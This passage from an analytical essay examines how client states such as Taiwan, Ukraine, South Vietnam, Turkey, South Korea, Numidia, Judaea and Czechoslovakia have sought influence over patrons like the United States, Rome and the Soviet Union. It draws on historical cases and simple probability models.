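This vote, though easy to cast, had the most dangerous consequences of the six contests. China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in the summer of 1995 and in March 1996, when Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. The precedent was also limited, as later Taiwanese presidents have entered the United States only in transit to other countries. When one of them, Tsai Ing-wen, met the speaker of the House on such a stop in 2023, China held three days of military exercises around Taiwan, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

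### Sanctions on Russia, 2026

The most recent contest concerned Ukraine, which depended on American help in its war with Russia and wanted tougher sanctions than Trump did. On 4 June 2026 the House voted 226 to 195 for a bill with more than $1 billion in aid, $8 billion in loans and new sanctions. Its supporters had collected 218 signatures on a discharge petition, which lets a majority of the House force a vote against the leadership's wishes. ABC13 Houston's *House passes bill to aid Ukraine and impose new sanctions on Russia* (2026) reported that supporters did not expect the Senate to pass it unless Trump endorsed it.

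A separate Russia sanctions bill had long been stalled in the Senate. On 10 July Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina who co-wrote it, announced an agreement on it with the White House. He died suddenly the next day. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, came to Washington for the funeral, met senators just before the first procedural vote on the bill, and watched the vote from the front row of the gallery. The Senate passed the bill by 86 to 11 on 7 August, according to Roll Call's *Long-stalled Russia sanctions bill passed by Senate* (2026). The House passed it on 16 September and Trump signed it two days later.

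The law gave Trump power to impose tariffs of up to 100% on goods from the five largest buyers of Russian oil or gas. Xinhua's *Trump signs Russia sanctions bill into law* (2026) quoted a statement by three House Democrats, who objected that it expanded the president's powers over tariffs while "failing to mandate sanctions on Russia". On 16 October, days before the measures were due to take effect, Trump waived nearly all of them. CBS News' *Trump waives tariffs on largest buyers of Russian oil* (2026) attributed the waiver to his wish to lower energy prices. According to Katola's *Trump defends Russia sanctions waiver* (2026), he also said he did not want to drive Russia away from peace talks, and blamed Zelenskyy's attacks on Russian refineries for the price of diesel. Members of both parties protested. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Trump would take up to 60 days, until mid-December,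 to assess the sanctions.

Zelenskyy had remarkable access, but the outcome shows that access can bring little influence. The bill moved only after Graham had agreed on terms with the White House, and Trump did not need Congress's approval to suspend what it had passed.

### Who got their way

| Contest | What the president wanted | Votes against him | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan Relations Act, 1979 | A law with no security commitment | More than two-thirds of both chambers | Carter signed the stronger version |
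| AWACS for Saudi Arabia, 1981 | To sell the aircraft | House 301–111; Senate 48–52 | The sale went ahead, with conditions |
| Loan guarantees for Israel, 1991–92 | To withhold them | No vote | Bush withheld them for about a year, then backed them in full |
| Iran agreement, 2015 | To keep it | Senate 58–42, with 60 needed | It survived until Trump left it in 2018 |
| Lee Teng-hui's visa, 1995 | To refuse it | House 396–0; Senate 97–1 | Clinton granted it |
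| Sanctions on Russia, 2026 | To control when they applied | Senate 86–11; House also passed it | Trump signed the law, then waived most of it |

Presidents got their way on arms, money and an agreement with a foreign power, while Congress prevailed on a visitor's status and on putting a commitment into law. But most of these victories were partial or short-lived. Israel was without its guarantees in late 1991, and Netanyahu appeared defeated in 2016, but neither result lasted.

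Voting rules explain some of the pattern. Reagan could win with half the Senate, and Obama needed 41 senators to prevent a vote or 34 to sustain a veto. Carter was the only one of these presidents who needed a majority to pass something of his own, so he had to accept what the majority wanted. Clinton could legally have ignored the 1995 resolution, but if Congress had made it binding, he would have needed 34 senators to sustain a veto, and only one had voted with him. In foreign affairs, the president usually has the advantage that defenders of existing policy have in Congress, because his decision stands unless opponents have the votes to overturn it. That advantage has grown on arms sales since 1981, because Congress can now block a sale only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

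Vote thresholds do not explain why Reagan could find 52 supporters and Clinton almost none. One reason is that senators could vote for Lee's visa without having to bear or answer for the consequences, while blocking the AWACS sale meant publicly weakening a new president. Another is that Reagan, Bush and Obama each staked their reputations on the result, and Clinton did not. Six cases are too few to tell how much each reason mattered, particularly because presidents choose which fights are worth the effort.

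### The fights that never became public

Presidents' record in disputes with a client's friends in Congress looks better than it should, because a president who expects to lose can give way quietly, and then there is no vote to count. Suppose a president has 100 such disputes and would win half of them if they all came to a vote. He predicts the result correctly four times in five and gives way whenever he expects to lose. He then fights 40 of the 50 disputes he would win and 10 of the 50 he would lose, so the public record shows him winning 80% of the time rather than 50%.

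Clients and their friends can also avoid defeats, which biases the record the other way. If they drop the fights they expect to lose, and their predictions are as accurate as the president's and independent of his, only 16 of the 100 disputes become public, and the president wins eight. His record is then accurate, but the other 84 disputes stay out of view. The real bias depends on which side forecasts better and which minds losing more. Presidents have more staff to count votes, while a lobby may accept losing a vote if the fight pleases its donors.

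Some of the quiet settlements are known. Carter made his concessions on the F-15s before the Senate voted in 1978, so the sale counts as a presidential win, although Israel's supporters had already changed its terms. In March 1991 the settlement favoured Bush, because Jewish organizations put off their request without a fight. A surviving note of a meeting is the main reason historians know that congressional leaders talked Truman out of formally suspending arms shipments to Chiang.

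## How a divided patron can fail its client

Carter, the elder Bush and Obama each faced members of Congress who were friendlier to a client than they were. Gerald Ford wanted to keep supplying South Vietnam, but Congress was less willing and controlled the money. A client with friends in one branch of government can still lose if the other branch has to approve what the client needs.

### South Vietnam, 1974–75

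American troops left South Vietnam in early 1973 under the Paris peace agreement, but its army still depended on American fuel, spare parts and ammunition. *The End of a Long War*, from the OSD Historical Office, reports that the administration asked for $1.45 billion in military aid for the fiscal year that began in July 1974. Congress authorized up to $1 billion but appropriated only $700 million, which was all the Pentagon could spend. The House voted 233 to 157 for a reduction on 6 August 1974, three days before Nixon resigned, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > House > Vote 862*.

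South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, could do little about the divisions in Washington. Few Americans had Vietnamese relatives, and his most important friend there had been Nixon, whom he had helped in 1968 by staying away from the peace talks. In private letters around the time of the Paris agreement, Nixon had promised to respond with force if North Vietnam broke the agreement. Congress had not seen the letters, and in 1973 it banned further American combat in Indochina.

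Thieu's main lobbyists were American officials. The ambassador in Saigon, Graham Martin, and the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted that he needed the full $1 billion. In January 1975 Ford asked for another $300 million, and 82 members of Congress wrote to him that more aid was not in the national interest. He then sent a bipartisan delegation to Saigon. Most of its members arrived with a poor opinion of Thieu, and embassy staff thought they treated him with appalling disrespect. Several decided to support some increase, mainly because North Vietnamese officers they met had been evasive about missing Americans. Soon afterwards the Democrats in both chambers united against further aid.

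In April 1975 President Ford asked Congress for $722 million in emergency military aid for South Vietnam. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger defended the request before a Senate committee, but Congress had approved none of the money when Saigon fell on 30 April.

Schlesinger had compared South Vietnam with Israel, a better-connected client, the previous September. According to JTA's *Schlesinger on Israel, South Vietnam*, he pointed out that Congress had approved $2.2 billion for Israel after the October 1973 war, three times what it was giving South Vietnam for a year. Israel had many more American voters on its side. But more than 50,000 Americans had died in the Vietnam War, and it is unlikely that any lobby could have overcome that.

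The cut weakened South Vietnam's forces. Military History Now's *The Fall of Saigon* (2025) reports that by late 1974 South Vietnamese soldiers were getting 85 rounds of ammunition a month and that aircraft could fly only a few hours. When North Vietnam attacked Phuoc Long province in December, Thieu decided not to reinforce it, partly because he knew Washington would not replace any aircraft he lost. The United States did nothing, and Hanoi's leaders concluded that it would not intervene later either.

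By December the Pentagon had committed only half of the $700 million, and it planned to keep a quarter in reserve until April unless the North launched a major assault. Inflation had cut the purchasing power of a soldier's pay by a third in two years. In a survey of 6,600 servicemen, more than 90% said their pay did not cover their families' food, clothing and shelter. War on the Rocks (2017) argues that Thieu also made the shortages worse by attacking and holding remote positions as if the Americans were still fighting beside him. He felt safer from a coup with his troops scattered. More aid would probably have prolonged the war, but it is much less clear that it would have changed the result.

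### Ukraine's $61 billion, 2023–24

Ukraine waited six months for money that majorities in both chambers were willing to vote for. On 20 October 2023 President Biden asked Congress for about $106 billion, of which $61 billion was for Ukraine and the rest mainly for Israel, Asian allies and the American border. He hoped that combining the requests would attract more votes, but Senate Republicans refused to proceed without stricter immigration rules.

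Zelenskyy flew to Washington in December 2023, met senators and the new speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and left without a commitment. In February 2024 Senate negotiators reached a compromise on the border. Donald Trump, who was running for president, opposed it, and most Republicans abandoned it. The Senate then passed the foreign aid alone by 70 to 29, but Johnson delayed a House vote on it for two months. On 20 April he allowed one, and the aid for Ukraine passed by 311 to 112. Republicans voted against it by 112 to 101, so it depended on Democratic votes.

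Ukraine's supporters had lobbied Johnson hard. He is a Southern Baptist, and Ukrainian Baptists told him how Russian forces treated their churches. Days before the vote he met a Ukrainian Baptist whose wife and baby son had died in a Russian drone strike on Odesa. But Johnson also cited the intelligence briefings he had received as speaker. Iran had just attacked Israel, whose aid was also awaiting a vote, and the House had turned some of Ukraine's money into a loan, an idea Trump had favoured. The meetings with the Baptists may have influenced Johnson, but he had enough other reasons to change his mind that nobody can be sure.

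The delay hurt Ukraine on the battlefield. The Pentagon used up its existing funds at the end of December and could send only one more package, worth $300 million, before the vote. On 10 April General Christopher Cavoli, the commander of American forces in Europe, told a House committee that Russia was firing five shells for every Ukrainian one. He expected the ratio to reach ten to one within weeks. Russia had captured the city of Avdiivka in February, and Biden blamed Congress. Ukraine was also short of soldiers and had been slow to build fortifications, so it might have lost the city even with more shells.

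Ukraine's relations with the two parties grew more difficult during the next election. In September 2024 Zelenskyy visited an ammunition factory in Pennsylvania, a closely contested state, with its Democratic governor. Johnson demanded that Zelenskyy dismiss his ambassador for organizing the trip. When Zelenskyy met Trump in the Oval Office the following February, JD Vance accused him of having campaigned for the opposition. Trump suspended military aid and intelligence sharing days later and restored them on 11 March after Ukraine agreed to a proposed ceasefire.

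Zelenskyy then tried to win Trump over with things Trump valued. Ukraine signed an agreement on its minerals in April 2025 and replaced its ambassador in Washington that summer. European governments began paying for American weapons for Ukraine. Many members of both parties in Congress still supported Ukraine and voted for sanctions on Russia in 2026. But the aid bill the House passed that June was far smaller than the 2024 package.

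### The arms embargo on Turkey, 1975–78

Turkey lost its supply of American weapons because Greece had more support in Congress. In July 1974 Greece's military government backed a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey responded by invading the island. Turkish forces used American arms, which American law allowed recipients to use only for limited purposes such as self-defence. Ford and Kissinger wanted to keep supplying Turkey, a NATO ally that bordered the Soviet Union.

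Gene Rossides, a Greek American lawyer with relatives in Cyprus, set up the American Hellenic Institute that August to lobby in Washington. Dozens of Greek American groups, many of them jealous of one another, were also involved, as were churches, so his claim that the institute "started the Greek American lobby" gives him rather too much credit. The Byrd Center's *The Turkish Arms Embargo Part I* describes letters from Greek Orthodox congregations in West Virginia to Senator Robert Byrd, who eventually needed a form letter to answer his mail on the subject. *Making Turkey Pay*, a book chapter on the campaign, adds that Armenian Americans helped and that the White House was at first poor at resisting.

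The campaign had two advantages besides its size. Rossides could argue that the law already required a cut-off, so members were voting to enforce it. Greece's friends in Congress also attached the ban to temporary spending bills that the government needed. Ford vetoed two of these in October 1974, and the House failed to override him. He accepted a third, which delayed the ban until December, and after a further delay it took effect on 5 February 1975. The White House complained in a fact sheet, included in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Restoration of Military Aid to Turkey*, that the ban covered even weapons Turkey had already paid for.

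Once the embargo was law, Turkey's friends needed a majority in both chambers to relax it. The Senate voted to do so, but on 24 July the House refused by 223 to 206, a result that nine switched votes would have reversed. Time's *Eyeless in Ankara* said that a "busy and effective Greek lobby" had played an important part in the outcome. Turkey, which had few voters in the United States, retaliated by taking over the American posts that monitored the Soviet Union.

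The administration lobbied hard, and in October the House voted 237 to 176 to ease the embargo. According to *House lifts arms ban on Turkey*, a contemporary news report, several members who switched their votes said the ban had failed to produce a settlement in Cyprus. Congress did not repeal the embargo until 1978, when the House voted 208 to 205 for repeal.

Time's *A Victory* attributed the Greek Americans' win partly to anger at Turkey's illegal use of the weapons and a feeling that Kissinger had mishandled the crisis and shown Congress too little respect. According to the Office of the Historian, Kissinger believed that Greek American members of Congress were sabotaging his negotiations. The embargo hurt Turkey but did little for Cyprus. Turkish troops stayed, and a week after the ban began, Turkish Cypriot leaders declared a separate state in the north.

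### Koreagate

South Korea also depended on Congress, and tried to buy its support. In March 1970 Nixon decided to withdraw 20,000 American soldiers, about a third of the force there. To compensate, he offered $1.5 billion over five years to modernize South Korea's army, which Congress would have to approve each year. The best account of South Korea's attempt to buy support is the House Subcommittee on International Organizations' *Investigation of Korean-American Relations* (1978).

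American officials had unintentionally encouraged South Korea's lobbying campaign in Washington. In August 1970 Vice-President Spiro Agnew spent almost six hours with South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, repeatedly explaining that Congress controlled funding. An aide to Agnew later guessed that the Koreans had concluded they were courting the wrong people. That autumn Park's officials met at the presidential residence to plan the campaign. They considered putting a businessman named Tongsun Park in charge of all their lobbying, but dropped the idea, partly because of rivalries among themselves. Instead they ran separate operations, which sometimes competed with each other.

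Tongsun Park gave parties for politicians and ran a private club in Washington that he had founded with help from the Korean Central Intelligence Agency. The United States financed South Korea's purchases of American rice under an aid programme called Food for Peace, and Park collected millions of dollars in commissions as the sales agent. He gave some of this aid-funded money to members of Congress as part of an effort to get more American aid. The New York Times (1978) estimated his payments at about $750,000 between 1970 and 1975. Two of the congressmen involved, Richard Hanna of California and Otto Passman of Louisiana, also wanted to sell their states' surplus rice.

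The executive branch knew much of this early. In 1971 and 1972, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover wrote to Kissinger and the attorney general that a congressman had taken payoffs and that Tongsun Park was acting under KCIA direction. Hoover added that the agency that had supplied the information wanted no investigation because the material was so sensitive. The subcommittee thought officials had other reasons for not acting, above all the need to keep South Korean troops fighting in Vietnam.

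Congress learned of the scheme at a June 1975 hearing on human rights, where Lee Jai Hyon, a former South Korean diplomat, testified that the KCIA planned to buy support in the United States. The Justice Department was not interested, so the subcommittee, chaired by Donald Fraser, began its own inquiry. The executive branch's tolerance had protected Seoul for years, but it could not stop a subcommittee that disliked Park's government for other reasons. The scandal became widely known in late 1976.

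In February 1977 the House voted 388 to 0 for an ethics investigation. Tongsun Park testified in 1978 in return for immunity and, according to WETA's *The District's Own Asian Gatsby* (2020), implicated fewer than ten members, most of whom had already left Congress. Investigators wanted to question Kim Dong Jo, a former ambassador whom a witness had seen filling envelopes with cash. South Korea claimed diplomatic immunity for him, and the State Department agreed because it feared that other countries might summon American envoys. In June 1978 the House voted 273 to 125 to cut $56 million in food aid over Kim's refusal to testify, according to The Press' *S. Korea set to defy U.S. threat in bribery case* (1978).

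Few people faced punishment. Hanna, the only member of Congress convicted in court, went to prison. A jury acquitted Passman. NZPA-Reuter's *S. Korean found guilty* reports that Hancho Kim, a businessman who had replaced Tongsun Park, was convicted of conspiring to pass $600,000 to congressmen, though no one proved that any of it reached them. The House Committee on Standards of Official Conduct's *Historical Summary of Conduct Cases in the House of Representatives* (2024) lists reprimands for three other Democrats, John McFall, Edward Roybal and Charles Wilson of California. Their offences were failing to report contributions, converting campaign money to personal use or making a false statement. Bribery may have been more common than these cases suggest, because the ambassador never testified in person and cash is hard to trace. But WETA quotes The Washington Post's admission that the press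 had blown the story "way out of proportion".

Fraser's subcommittee concluded that the campaign had not materially changed troop levels or Congress's approval of the $1.5 billion, which came two years late. Fraser was hardly neutral, since he had written the amendment that cut South Korea's military aid in 1974 over human rights. But the damage to Seoul's standing is well documented. In November 1977, a House committee refused to consider transferring $800 million in weapons to South Korea while Seoul was withholding witnesses.

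This refusal had an unplanned benefit for Seoul. President Carter wanted to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea, but had promised to strengthen the South Korean army first. Congressman Les Aspin observed in 1978 that the scandal might therefore be the main thing keeping the troops there. Congress approved the weapons later that year, and Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979, mainly because of new estimates of North Korea's strength.

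### What a client needs, and from which party

The access-point model, in which one friend can block a change but new money needs every approval, explains much of this. Even a client with very good friends, and so an 80% chance at each of five necessary approvals, gets all five on a given attempt only 33% of the time and needs about three attempts on average. Ukraine's experience was roughly like this, with its money stalling in December and February before passing in April. During a war, a client can lose territory because of such a delay, even if it eventually wins the vote.

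South Vietnam fits the model less well. Congress had turned so strongly against the war that Thieu's chances were poor at every point, and a friendly committee chairman could not have saved him. But if Ford could have decided alone, Saigon would have had its money. Turkey's case also shows that a rival can get past the president's veto by attaching measures to bills he needs to sign. The rival then gains the defender's advantage, as Turkey found when its friends fell nine votes short in 1975.

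Secret payments are more likely to be exposed as more people become involved, because each additional recipient or courier might talk. If a client makes 30 payments and each has an independent 3% chance of coming to light, the chance that at least one does is about 60%. A divided government is also more likely to include someone who wants to investigate.

Clients that rely on one party have fewer people to persuade, but they risk losing most of their support when that party is out of power. Suppose a client that stays neutral gets 50 units of help from either party, while one that takes sides gets 80 when its friends govern and 10 when they do not. Taking sides then brings more help on average only if its friends govern more than 57% of the time. American elections are too close for a client to count on that, and the risk is worse for a client that could not survive a period with little help.

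Siding with one party is a better bet when a friendly president can deliver what the client wants in one decision. Netanyahu could risk offending Democrats in 2015 because a later Republican president could abandon the Iran agreement on his own. Taking sides is also a better bet when the other party is already hostile, because the client has less to lose. It is worst for a client that needs a new appropriation every year. Thieu got the president he preferred in 1968, but by 1974 he depended on a Democratic Congress to keep his army supplied.

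A client cannot always stay neutral in its patron's domestic politics. In July 2019 Trump asked Zelenskyy to investigate Joe Biden, then a likely opponent in the next election. Zelenskyy tried to avoid taking either side, but the House impeached Trump that December over the pressure he had put on Ukraine.

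## The view that the patron's institutions decide, tested on united and closed patrons

South Vietnam's loss of American aid in 1974 fits the fourth explanation, that the patron's institutions determine how much a client can do. If this explanation is right, the United States is a poor guide to other patrons, because it is unusually divided and open.

### Getting in and getting a decision

The German political scientist Thomas Risse, who published his early work as Risse-Kappen, developed this view in the 1990s. He studied campaigners, scientists and companies that try to change a foreign state's policy. In his Spanish-language review of the research, *Avances en el estudio de las relaciones transnacionales y la política mundial* (1999), Risse describes two obstacles they face. They have to get into the state's political system and then help build a coalition large enough to change the decision.

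Centralization makes a patron harder for outsiders to enter, because the government can refuse visas and few other people are worth approaching. But it also makes a winning coalition easier to build, because outsiders may need only a handful of leaders. In a fragmented state such as the United States, outsiders get in easily but have to win over many people, may provoke an opposing coalition and often see their gains reversed. Risse suggests that access and influence may even be inversely related.

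Risse's main evidence is the spread of "common security", the idea that rivals can be safe only together and not at each other's expense. An international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme published a report on it in 1982. One member was Georgy Arbatov, who ran a Moscow institute that studied the United States. *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations* compares what happened next in three countries. Under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union until 1982, contacts between Western arms control experts and Soviet scholars had almost no effect on policy. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and listened to people like Arbatov, and within four years of the report the idea was shaping Soviet policy. In West Germany it took about ten years, because its supporters had to win over parties, churches and trade unions, but by then even the conservatives accepted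 it. The idea never caught on in Washington.

American scientists and campaigners had easy access to their own political system but still failed to win a halt to nuclear testing. In 1986 an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake sensors near both countries' nuclear test sites to show that each side could detect the other's explosions. The House of Representatives voted that autumn for a one-year halt to testing, but the Reagan administration, Republicans in Congress and some leading Democrats then defeated the measure.

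Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found that foreign disarmament advocates had considerable success in the Soviet Union in the 1980s, on nuclear testing and missile defence. As the country changed after 1989, they were freer to promote their ideas but less effective in getting them carried out. Evangelista's chapter on the same subject, *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia* (1995), opens with an explanation by Gorbachev's foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that people obey directives from above only if they share the leaders' interests or are bound to them by obedience and fear. Once those bonds weakened, winning over the leader was no longer enough. Risse-Kappen (1995), in *Structures of governance and transnational relations*, also concluded that the foreigners' effect on Russian arms control policy shrank when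 the country's structure changed.

Success after entry may not show influence, because a leader who controls access can admit only people he already half agrees with. Suppose 100 foreign groups each make a request to two states. The leader of the closed state admits ten groups and grants eight of their requests, most of which appealed to him anyway. The open state hears all 100 groups and grants 20 requests. The closed state grants 80% of the requests it hears and the open state 20%, but the open state grants more than twice as many. Risse acknowledges part of this problem when he says that Gorbachev's outlook had to be favourable before the experts could affect him.

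These outsiders were also scientists and campaigners, who have no bases to offer or army to withhold. But a client government faces the same two obstacles. The asymmetry of coherence that Keohane and Nye described, in which the client is more united than its patron, gives it no advantage if the patron is just as united. Krasner thought even an American president could come close to such unity by choosing whom to listen to.

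### Rome under the Senate and under Augustus

Rome can be compared with itself because it remained a patron while its institutions changed. In the second century BC the Senate managed relations with client kings, but citizens' assemblies elected officials and could overrule the Senate. Any of ten tribunes could also veto public business. A century later, after a series of civil wars, one man controlled the armies.

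#### Jugurtha

Numidia was a client kingdom in what is now mainly Algeria. The Roman historian Sallust tells the story of its king, Jugurtha, in *The Jugurthine War*, written about 70 years after the events. As a young man, Jugurtha commanded Numidian troops alongside the Roman army in Spain, where Roman friends told him that everything at Rome was for sale. According to Sallust, his commander, Scipio Aemilianus, advised him to seek the friendship of the Roman people as a whole, because it was dangerous to buy from a few men what belonged to many.

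In 118 BC Jugurtha inherited the kingdom with his two cousins. He had one murdered and drove out the other, Adherbal, who appealed to the Senate. Jugurtha's envoys arrived with gold and silver, and Sallust says that many senators went from anger to sympathy. The Senate sent ten commissioners to divide the kingdom between the two men. Sallust says Jugurtha bribed most of the commissioners and got the richer half, though Adherbal's share included the capital, Cirta, and the better harbours.

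Jugurtha besieged Cirta in 112 BC. Two Roman embassies came to Africa, but neither stopped him. When the town surrendered, he killed Adherbal and many of the Italian traders who had helped to defend it. His friends in the Senate tried to stall the debate, but Gaius Memmius, who was about to become a tribune, told the public that a few senators were protecting a murderer. The Senate became afraid and voted for war.

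Jugurtha kept using payments to delay Rome. The consul who invaded Numidia in 111 soon granted him peace in return for 30 elephants, some livestock and a little silver. Memmius then persuaded an assembly to bring Jugurtha to Rome under safe conduct, so that he could name the men he had paid. Jugurtha came and bribed a different tribune, Gaius Baebius, who forbade him to answer when Memmius called on him to speak. One bribed tribune out of ten was enough to stop the inquiry that day, as the model of access points would predict.

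But this friend could not protect Jugurtha for long. While in Rome, Jugurtha arranged the murder of a rival claimant to his throne, and the Senate ordered him out of Italy. The war resumed, and after a humiliating Roman defeat the people set up a special court to try those who had helped Jugurtha. According to Cicero, it convicted four former consuls, including the head of the commission that had divided Numidia. The Romans captured Jugurtha in 105 and he died in a Roman prison.

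Jugurtha's money may have bought him about five years, though Sallust is a hostile witness who despised the Roman nobility and had been expelled from the Senate himself. Senators also had honest reasons to avoid a war in Africa, since the Cimbri, a people migrating from the north, had beaten a Roman army in 113. The convictions give the bribery charge some support, but the jurors were political enemies of the men they tried. The story shows fairly well how Jugurtha's position collapsed. His friends in the Senate could not keep the matter there once Memmius took it to the public.

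#### Herod

Herod, who ruled Judaea from 37 to 4 BC, only had to please one or two people at a time. The main account is by the Jewish historian Josephus, writing about a century later. Herod owed his throne to Mark Antony and supported him in the civil war against Octavian, the future emperor Augustus. After Octavian won at Actium in 31 BC, Herod sailed to meet him on Rhodes. He took off his crown, admitted that he had been loyal to Antony and asked Octavian to consider what kind of friend he had been, not whose friend. Octavian gave him the crown back.

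Josephus or his source probably composed the speech, but Herod did keep his kingdom. He changed sides in a single meeting, which would have been impossible if he had needed a few hundred senators to forgive him. He then supplied Octavian's army with water and wine on its march to Egypt and gave him 800 talents, about 20 tonnes of silver. Octavian enlarged his kingdom.

Herod also cultivated Marcus Agrippa, the emperor's leading general and later his son-in-law. Josephus says that Augustus liked Herod better than anyone except Agrippa, and that Agrippa liked him better than anyone except Augustus. When people from Gadara, a Greek city under Herod's rule, brought complaints to Agrippa, he refused to hear them and sent them back to Herod in chains. In 14 BC Herod brought ships to the Black Sea to join one of Agrippa's expeditions. On the way home they stopped in Ionia, on the coast of modern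 Turkey, where the Jewish communities complained that their Greek neighbours were ignoring their privileges. Agrippa confirmed the privileges, citing his friendship with Herod. The king of the emigrants' ancestral country had helped them get a hearing, the reverse of the usual diaspora lobby.

Around 9 BC Herod sent troops into the neighbouring Arab kingdom of Nabataea, with the consent of the Roman governors in Syria. Syllaeus, the Nabataean king's chief minister, was in Rome and told Augustus that Herod had killed 2,500 people, though Josephus puts the dead at a few dozen. Augustus asked only whether Herod had taken an army there. When he heard that Herod had, Augustus wrote to him that he had once treated him as a friend and would now treat him as a subject. He also refused to receive Herod's envoys.

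Nobody else in Rome could reverse this, and Herod regained his influence only when his adviser Nicolaus of Damascus won over Augustus. Nicolaus gained an audience by joining some Arabs who had come to accuse Syllaeus. He showed that the story was exaggerated, and Augustus reconciled with Herod and condemned Syllaeus. Josephus drew heavily on a history that Nicolaus wrote, so his account may overstate Nicolaus's skill.

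Herod's fall and recovery show how exposed a client is when it has only one friend. Suppose each friend has a 10% chance each year of dying, losing office or changing his mind. A client whose only friend is the ruler has a 48% chance of still having him after seven years. With five such friends in a republic, any one of whom can block a hostile measure, it has a 96% chance of keeping at least one over the same period.

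According to Josephus, Herod also left 1,000 talents to Augustus in his will and about 500 to the emperor's wife, children, friends and freedmen. After Herod's death in 4 BC his sons sailed to Rome to argue over the kingdom, and a Jewish delegation asked Augustus not to appoint a king at all. Augustus split the territory among three of the sons. He also returned his own legacy to the family, apart from a few keepsakes, so the money probably did not buy the decision.

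Jugurtha and Herod differed in their conduct as well as in the institutions they faced. Jugurtha destroyed a fellow client and killed Italians, while Herod kept order on a frontier that Augustus cared about. Jugurtha's grandfather, Masinissa, had served the Republic loyally and died with a large kingdom. So both systems rewarded good service, but under the Republic more people's opinions of that service mattered.

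### The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia in 1968

In early 1968 Alexander Dubček became leader of the Communist Party in Czechoslovakia, a client of the Soviet Union, and began the reforms known as the Prague Spring. He relaxed censorship and let new political clubs form. The leaders of other Soviet clients feared that his example would spread, especially Walter Ulbricht in East Germany and Władysław Gomułka in Poland. *Operation Danube Reconsidered* describes Brezhnev as much calmer than either of them when the Communist leaders met in Dresden on 23 March, but he sent the army into Czechoslovakia five months later.

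A client that wanted to affect this decision had very few people to approach. Kramer's *Ukraine and the Soviet-Czechoslovak Crisis of 1968 (Part 2)* uses Ukrainian archives to show that the Politburo, the small committee that ran the Soviet Union, decided policy and told lower officials what to think. Top officials, often Brezhnev himself, had to approve every significant article or broadcast about Czechoslovakia. The Politburo also checked how officials carried out its orders, so a client could gain little by befriending a ministry.

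#### The letter

In August 1968 five members of the Czechoslovak party leadership who opposed Dubček's course wrote to Brezhnev without Dubček's knowledge, asking him to intervene. In the letter, published by the Wilson Center Digital Archive as *Letter from Czech Communist Politicians to Brezhnev Requesting Soviet Intervention* (1968), they wrote that "right-wing forces" had prepared the ground for a counterrevolutionary coup, and requested assistance "with all the means at your disposal". They wrote in Russian so that Brezhnev would read it quickly, and asked him to keep it secret. The signatories were Vasil Biľak, Alois Indra, Drahomír Kolder, Oldřich Švestka and Antonín Kapek.

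The letter reached Brezhnev through Petro Shelest, the Ukrainian party leader and a member of the Politburo. *Shelest's Account of the Transfer of the 'Letter of Invitation'* (Shelest 1968), taken from his diary, describes the handover. Shelest met Biľak during a conference in Bratislava and reminded him that Moscow was waiting for the letter he had promised. Biľak was nervous and asked for more time. At eight in the evening on 3 August, the two men went to a public lavatory, where a KGB officer passed the envelope from Biľak to Shelest. Shelest writes that Brezhnev took it with trembling hands, thanked him and said "we won't forget this."

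The account of this scene comes from Shelest, who got at least one detail wrong or misheard it, since he lists 11 signatories. The evidence for the letter itself is stronger. According to the Security Services Archive's *Two Letters from Czechoslovakia*, experts who examined it in 1992 judged four of the signatures genuine and Kolder's most probably so, but they could not prove by technical means that the letter dated from 1968.

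#### Did it change the decision?

Moscow had prepared to intervene before the letter existed. *Nové zdroje o sovietskom rozhodovacom procese v priebehu československej krízy 1968* (Williams 1998), a Slovak article on the new archival sources, dates the preparations to July. Soviet officials began drafting appeals to the Czechoslovak people and army on 20 July, explaining that the troops had come at the request of a "revolutionary government", and the Politburo approved the texts a week later. On 24 July Soviet officers told their Hungarian colleagues that the coming manoeuvres were really meant to defeat a counterrevolution.

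The Soviet leaders expected Dubček's colleagues to split when the two leaderships met at the border town of Čierna on 29 July. His colleagues stayed united, partly because public support for Dubček had frightened his opponents, and the Politburo settled for an agreement and postponed the invasion. The letter came five days later, but the final decision came only on 17 August, two weeks after the letter. If the letter had been decisive, Brezhnev would probably have acted sooner.

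The letter was still useful to Brezhnev, who later used it as a formal justification for invading. The appeals printed in July depended on somebody having issued the invitation, and the letter had five names on it. It may also have encouraged Brezhnev to think that the hardliners could form a new government. But they could not take over when the troops arrived on the night of 20 August, and Moscow had to bring Dubček to the Kremlin and negotiate with him. Dubček stayed in office until the following April.

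The signatories of the letter were a faction inside the client, and they used the patron against their own leader. The Czechoslovak government did not want an invasion, so the invasion was hardly an example of a client getting its way, although Moscow presented it as a response to a client's request. According to Shelest's diary, Moscow had been asking for the letter, so it is also hard to say who was using whom.

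Williams thinks instead that a fairly united Politburo decided to invade because it had lost patience with Dubček, who avoided meetings, chose allies Moscow distrusted and repeatedly promised to restore control without doing so. This contradicts Jiří Valenta's 1979 theory that a coalition of party bosses, KGB officials and generals had pushed Brezhnev into invading. Valenta later accepted that the leaders had probably been unanimous by the end. If Williams is right, a client had no rival factions to exploit. Brezhnev treated the matter as a breach of personal trust, telling Czechoslovak leaders in October 1968 that there had to be "political love" between them.

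Ulbricht and Gomułka pressed for the course Moscow eventually took, so their contribution is hard to isolate. They had been alarmed since March, so their alarm does not explain why the invasion came in August. In May, the Hungarian leader János Kádár urged his fellow leaders to judge the situation more calmly. They ignored him, and he sent troops along with the others. Kádár had the same access to Brezhnev as Ulbricht and Gomułka did, but Brezhnev listened to those two, who shared his fears.

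#### What Shelest told Moscow

Shelest's reports from Ukraine are better evidence of influence than the letter. He feared that Czechoslovak ideas were spreading to western Ukraine, where people could read Ukrainian-language newspapers printed across the border. Kramer finds that Shelest sent memoranda to the Politburo more than once a week, sometimes more than once a day, selecting material that made the Prague Spring look dangerous. Only KGB chairman Yuri Andropov pressed harder for force.

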